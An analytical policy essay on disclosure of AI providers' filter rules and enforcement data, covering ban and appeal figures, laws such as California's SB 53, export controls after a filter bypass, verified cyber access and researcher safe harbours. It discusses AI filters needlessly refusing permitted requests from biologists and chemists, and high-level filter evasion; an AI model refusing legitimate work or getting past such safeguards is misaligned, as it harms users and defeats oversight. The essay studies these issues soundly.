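Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic doesn't explain either change. Perhaps its detectors became less precise, or its staff became more willing to admit mistakes. A campaign against people who open accounts in bulk could explain the growth in bans, but not the higher share of successful appeals. The totals also combine very different offences. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists both repeated breaches of its usage policy and opening an account from an unsupported country as reasons for a ban.

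At least 42,000 bans were wrong by Anthropic's own judgement. If uncontested bans were wrong as often as contested ones, the total number of mistaken bans would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably well below that, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but nobody outside the company can tell how far below.

OpenAI publishes less in its main report, *Trust & transparency*, which gives figures for government requests and for reports of child sexual abuse material (126,597 in the first half of 2026), but not for bans or appeals. The company also publishes case studies of selected bans. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) summarised one report of these cases, which covered romance scammers and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The case studies show what kinds of misuse OpenAI catches, but a company is unlikely to choose its mistakes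 as examples.

OpenAI provides more figures in its European reports. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counted warnings to users as suspensions, and that one piece of content could lead to several recorded actions. OpenAI's suspension figures are therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's ban figures.

Neither company regularly reports how often its filters block harmless requests. In the section on accuracy and possible error in its European report for 2024, OpenAI described a new moderation model as 42% better on one internal test. The measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages a classifier's performance over every possible threshold. Users face only one threshold, so they can't tell from this improvement how often the filter is wrong. Anthropic has published several rates in research papers and launch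 announcements, but these cover particular tests and versions, and its half-yearly report includes none.

| Figure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | Worldwide total every half-year | Case studies, and European figures that count warnings as suspensions |
| Reasons for bans | A general list without numbers | Categories in the European report |
| Appeals and reversals | Worldwide totals | Complaints in the European report |
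| Requests blocked, by category | Not in the half-yearly report | Not in the main report |
| Harmless requests blocked | Scattered research figures | An improvement on a test, without a rate |

Appeals can't fill the last two rows, because both companies designed them for enforcement against accounts. A chemist whose question is wrongly blocked by the filter may complain or rephrase it, but no one records a successful appeal. Even for enforcement, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may" notify users and give reasons. A low number of complaints would therefore be poor evidence that a filter works well. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested the channel Europeans use to report harmful answers and found that OpenAI didn't respond to 19 of 20 reports (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*).

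### What a report on a filter should contain

Anyone designing such a report could start from *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026). It proposes that the makers of classifiers that detect child abuse images, grooming and self-harm publish short, standard documents on how each classifier works and where it fails. The documents would break down error rates by kind of image and by the skin tone, gender, age and region of the people shown. Vinay Rao, one of the writers, used to run Anthropic's safeguards team.

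François and colleagues answer the evasion objection by pointing out that attackers find weaknesses anyway and that a safe system shouldn't depend on any single defence. This is a good argument for publishing general performance but a weaker one for publishing every failure. If a provider reported that its weapons filter misses twice as many requests in one language, evaders would know which language to use. The provider can fix such a gap before reporting it. Wrongful blocks are safer to describe in detail, because an evader gains little from learning that chemists are blocked more often than other users.

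A provider could measure those errors by having reviewers check a random sample of blocked requests in each category against its published rules. The reviewers would sort these requests into those that the rules forbid, harmless ones in the safety margin, and mistakes. With a sample of 1,000, each group's share would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Suppose they found that 20% were forbidden, 60% were in the margin and 20% were mistakes. Security researchers could argue that the margin was too wide, and engineers would know how much to improve the classifier.

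The share of blocks that were mistakes isn't enough by itself, since a filter can improve it by blocking many more requests that really are forbidden. The report should therefore also include:

- the number of requests screened and blocked in each category
- the share of ordinary users who met at least one block
- the rate of wrongful blocks among people who work in the field, such as biologists
- an overall estimate of missed requests, as a range
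- the model, the dates and any changes to the rules or the threshold

The rate of wrongly blocked questions among people who work in the field matters because an average over all users hides it. If 1 customer in 1,000 is a biologist and the filter wrongly blocks a tenth of biologists' questions, those errors add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate, assuming biologists ask as many questions as everyone else. The provider could estimate the rate for biologists from a panel of volunteers, without guessing anyone's profession from private conversations.

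Facebook's sampling method wouldn't work for requests the filter missed, because requests for help with a weapon are too rare to turn up in a random sample. The provider would have to estimate the number missed with a stronger classifier and allow for those the classifier also missed. It could also report the results of attack trials, with the number of testers and the hours they spent.

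## Disclosure to regulators, auditors and verified users

A provider that considers a detail too dangerous to publish can still show it to a few people. It can let a government laboratory attack its filter, give an auditor records of attacks the filter missed, or loosen the filter for a security firm whose identity it has checked. Lawmakers have so far relied on both public summaries and confidential reports.

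### What AI laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. These companies must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

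Every company the law covers must also list "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of a new model. A usage policy would probably satisfy this. The law doesn't mention a filter's rule text, its threshold or the harmless requests it blocks. A needlessly strict filter isn't a catastrophic risk, so the law has no provision that a wrongly blocked biologist could invoke.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. A provider could therefore leave out the disguises it tests against, as long as it disclosed and explained the omission.

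The largest developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries. The office's first public report on safety incidents, with anonymised totals, is due in January 2027.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it. A company that promises its filter will stop a particular attack therefore takes a legal risk that a company with a vaguer framework avoids. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, which reduces but doesn't eliminate this risk.

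Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a similar law nearly three months before California's governor signed this one. It would make companies publish their frameworks, allow redactions and ban lying about compliance. Anthropic argued that legislation would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures they now make voluntarily. It opposed rigid government standards because methods of testing models go out of date within months. That is a reason not to fix a threshold in law, but a company can publish its rules with a date and replace the text when they change.

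The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives regulators much more information than it gives the public. Companies that sign its chapter on safety send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching those duties since August 2026.

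California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, comes closest to requiring a company to publish a filter's rules. Since January 2026, operators of chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user have needed a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. They must publish details of the protocol on their websites. Parents can use these details to compare products, and users in distress can learn what will happen if they mention suicide. Disclosure is safer here than for a weapons filter because most affected users are not trying to defeat the protocol. Some may still disguise a question as fiction, so an operator has reason to describe its response in full and say less about the phrases that trigger it.

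| Rules | What the public can read | What companies may leave out | Who sees more |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Risk framework and a report on each new model | Trade secrets and details that affect security or public safety | The state, for internal risks and serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Details that would weaken safeguards, and commercial secrets | The EU's AI Office |
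| California, SB 243 | Details of the self-harm protocol | Users' personal information | A state office, which from July 2027 receives yearly reports that include the number of crisis referrals |

### Government tests of Fable 5's filter

The US government got involved in the details of a filter three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. On 12 June 2026 it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to selected partners for cyber defence. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

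The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic tested the technique and concluded that it had exposed no unique ability, since less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead attributed the government's action to the company's response to the problem. Outsiders couldn't easily judge how serious the bypass was, because Anthropic didn't publish its detailed list of what the filter should block until July.

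Anthropic trained a new classifier, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic, whose safeguards were being tested, reported that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", but it published no figures from the tests with the announcement. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

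Testers can measure how often attacks succeed without reading a filter's constitution. They do need its rules to identify wrongly blocked requests, because they have to know what the provider meant to allow. Officials worried about cyberattacks also have little reason to look for these mistakes. The new classifier blocked more ordinary debugging, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work. Private disclosure to a government can therefore make a filter stricter without giving affected users a chance to object.

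Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report significant ways around the filters, and share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. Anthropic had been working with officials on an executive order that President Trump signed in early June. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the order asked companies to provide new models 30 days before general release. It divided the testing among several national security organisations rather than giving CAISI the central role.

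Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

Anthropic could publish these criteria safely because they describe the consequences of a bypass, not how to perform one. If there had been an agreed scale in June, the company and the government could at least have argued about the same question.

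### A testing framework that outsiders can't read

Government testing can reassure the public only if people know what a model has to do to pass. The executive order led to a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which the White House finished in August 2026 but did not publish. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn which companies the framework covered, what criteria the testers used or which "trusted partners" had early access. It warned that people might suspect favouritism when a model passed and political motives when one failed.

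Later events support the factual part of this criticism. The framework was still unpublished in mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The government released 132 pages in September, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

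Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. The records included a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

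The government cited exemptions for classified information, secrets that another statute protects, and privileged internal documents to withhold the framework itself. The last is a doubtful basis for withholding a finished policy, since courts generally don't let agencies use it to hide rules they have adopted. The government might answer that a voluntary framework isn't a rule, but companies that had just watched it stop a product's release may not see the framework as entirely voluntary.

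In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for publication of the framework's text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the large companies had already read it, while developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. A press report, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), described a planned exemption that would matter most to those developers, who would have to rely on journalists to find out whether it applied to them.

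The Cato Institute accepts that officials should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but wants them to publish the rest, including the definition of a covered model and the criteria for testing it. The same approach would suit a provider that cites government tests as proof that its filter is sound. It could publish what the testers tried to obtain, how long they spent and what counted as success, without describing the techniques that worked.

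### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents that a company would not publish. In October 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies, and the agency plans to make senior executives testify, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC opened the inquiry that summer, and a spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

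The agency is asking for marketing materials along with internal records, so it can compare a company's public claims with its practice. If a provider advertised that its filter rarely interrupted biologists and its records showed otherwise, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. Precise claims are the easiest to disprove, so a cautious company may make fewer of them. The FTC can also act against unfair practices that involve no false statement, but the incidents behind this inquiry mostly concern what models did in testing. Nothing known about the demands suggests that needless refusals are a priority.

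The inquiry, like New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, may uncover more than a published rule would, but the agency has to keep much of what companies hand over confidential. Users may not learn the result for years, or may never learn it if the agency drops the case.

### Verified access

Professionals whose work resembles misuse can apply to have the filter loosened. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber both check applicants' identity and work.

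| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access | Trusted Access, and a more permissive model called GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Individuals | Defense Access only | May apply |
| What applicants provide | Proof of identity, a description of their security work, a declaration about their security controls | Information about identity, trustworthiness, security expertise and intended work |
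| Work for clients | Needs separate approval | Only on systems the user has explicit permission to test, without giving clients access |
| Limits after approval | The usage policy still applies, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access | Some safeguards and refusals remain |

Anthropic's ordinary models help anyone review code, fix known flaws and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. However, the filters may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to confirm that a flaw is exploitable. Anthropic gives each approved applicant the highest access level it considers justified. It decides on Specialized Access together with the US government.

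OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares answers to the same kind of request at different access levels. When a user asks for code that exploits a published flaw in web software, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses or offers a defensive alternative, while the verified version writes the code. When asked to run the exploit against a live web address, the verified version also refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program to do it and tests the program on a local copy.

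Verified defenders also got fewer refusals when analysing malware or checking that a repair worked. Requests to steal passwords, deploy malware, hide on a victim's system or attack other people's systems stayed blocked. OpenAI has since released more capable models, but these examples are still a good guide to what to publish. Applicants can see which level of access they need, and readers without access can see what the ordinary filter treats as too risky.

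These programmes exist for users like a penetration tester whom a bank has hired to attack its network. She would probably qualify under OpenAI's rules if the bank had given explicit permission. Under Anthropic's rules, her access depends on whether she has an employer. A security firm can apply for Red Team Access and then for approval to use Claude on clients' systems. Anthropic offers freelancers only Defense Access, and they can't apply to serve clients because only an administrator of an approved organisation can do so. The bank could perhaps apply itself and give her one of its seats.

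### What verified access leaves unsolved

Verified access does not help a toxicology student whose exam question falls within the safety margin. Both programmes concern cybersecurity, and a similar one for biology would probably admit laboratories before students. Occasional users have the least reason to spend time applying and know the least about what the filter allows.

Loosening the filter for professionals might also delay improvements for everyone else. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 50,000 requests a day, and verified professionals send 30,000 of them. Once the provider loosens the filter for these users, 20,000 mistaken blocks a day remain, but the people best able to explain the errors no longer encounter them. A provider can guard against this by continuing to measure errors among unverified users and asking verified users to review samples of blocked requests.

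Verification also moves some of the secrecy from the filter to the admission decision. Anthropic lists the factors that may lead it to turn down an organisation, including its main business, its legal environment, and whether it mostly serves military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Applicants can learn from these lists what kind of evidence to send, but not how much is enough or how reviewers weigh the factors. A small firm in a country that Anthropic considers risky might never learn whether it was turned down for its location or its work.

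Admission criteria are safer to publish than detection signals. A fraudster who learns that Anthropic checks a company's identity still has to obtain a convincing identity. A provider has good reason to hide any weaknesses in its checks, such as a reviewer trusting any official-looking website. It could still publish example decisions, such as admitting a freelance tester with three signed contracts and refusing a new company with no verifiable clients. It could also report how many applications it received and approved, and let refused applicants ask for a second review.

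Independent researchers have a harder time because they look for the filter's mistakes. To measure how often a filter blocks harmless questions, a researcher has to send hundreds of borderline ones, which looks much like an attempt at evasion. She may lose her account, and under Anthropic's billing rule she may have to pay for some of the refusals.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. The companies ran access programmes for selected researchers, but Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants. They based these observations on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues,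 so the problems are real but their frequency is unknown. Two of the companies have since expanded the ways outsiders can gain access.

Longpre and colleagues propose two protections for good-faith research. A legal safe harbour would stop companies from suing researchers who follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from suspending researchers' accounts for doing this work. A company could keep people evading its filters from claiming the same protection by letting universities or nonprofits decide which researchers qualify, or by giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal. The first option would also reduce favouritism, because the company would no longer choose which researchers to protect.

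Signatories of the EU code of practice promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the findings. Evaluators have to meet conditions such as leaving users' data alone and reporting flaws responsibly. The promise concerns research on systemic risks, so a researcher studying how a filter treats chemistry students might not benefit.

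### The providers' replies

The providers' best argument for verification is that no published text can distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal who asks for the same code. OpenAI says it expects to admit more people as it gets better at confirming who they are, which systems they are testing and whether they have permission. Anthropic also says it aims to reach defenders as widely as it responsibly can.

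They can also defend treating organisations and individuals differently. A company with staff accounts, security controls and a reputation is easier to hold responsible than an individual, and has more to lose if its access is withdrawn. Anyone who steals a verified account also gets its weaker filter, which is why both companies require strong login protection. Anthropic also keeps data from the programme to detect misuse and, by default, requires that people can review what its automated monitoring flags.

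These arguments justify giving different people different access, but not keeping the ordinary filter's rules from the people still subject to it. A provider can publish both what everyone may ask and what verified users may ask, and still check identities before it applies the second list.

For researchers who want to report weaknesses, Anthropic opened a channel in June 2026 on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. The channel is for reports of ways past the filter, so it doesn't help a researcher who finds that the filter wrongly blocks nurses.

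### Comparing the three audiences

| Who sees the criteria | Notice | Contestability | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All users can plan their requests | Anyone can object, but the provider may ignore them | Evaders can read everything from the start |
| Auditors and regulators | None for users unless the auditors publish their findings | Auditors can challenge the provider with its own records, but users have to trust them | Low if there are few readers, but a leak could expose the most sensitive details |
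| Verified users | Good for their own work | They can question their own access, but seldom the general rule | High, because there are many readers and thieves can take over accounts |

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of readers. If each of n people independently has a probability p of leaking a document, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.5%, that chance is about 5% for ten auditors and more than 99% for a thousand verified users. In practice, some readers are more trustworthy than others, and one who expects others to leak may become careless. Still, a provider should treat anything it shows to thousands of customers as public, as the leak of Facebook's manuals for its contractors suggests.

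Verified users are therefore poor candidates for confidential disclosure of the criteria, and the programmes don't offer it. They give these users a looser filter, and the users learn its limits by using it. If a provider wrote down those limits for them, it would gain little by hiding the text from everyone else.

Auditors are a much better audience for thresholds, detection signals and records of missed attacks. The value of an audit depends on who chooses the auditor. Longpre and colleagues warn of conflicts of interest when companies select their own evaluators, and a government that values security above convenience may be no more neutral about blocking harmless requests. An auditor of a biology filter should therefore test for needless blocks as well as missed attacks, and biologists should have a say in choosing the auditor.

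An auditor can also make a provider's published figures believable. Suppose a provider states that its filter blocks 40% of requests to scan public systems for known flaws. An auditor draws 1,000 such requests at random from the provider's records and finds that the filter blocked 460. If the true rate were 40%, samples of that size would usually give a figure within 3 percentage points of it, so the published rate is almost certainly too low. The auditor can publish a corrected estimate without revealing any of the requests. If the auditor's contract allowed reporting only to the provider, security analysts would keep planning their work around the wrong rate.
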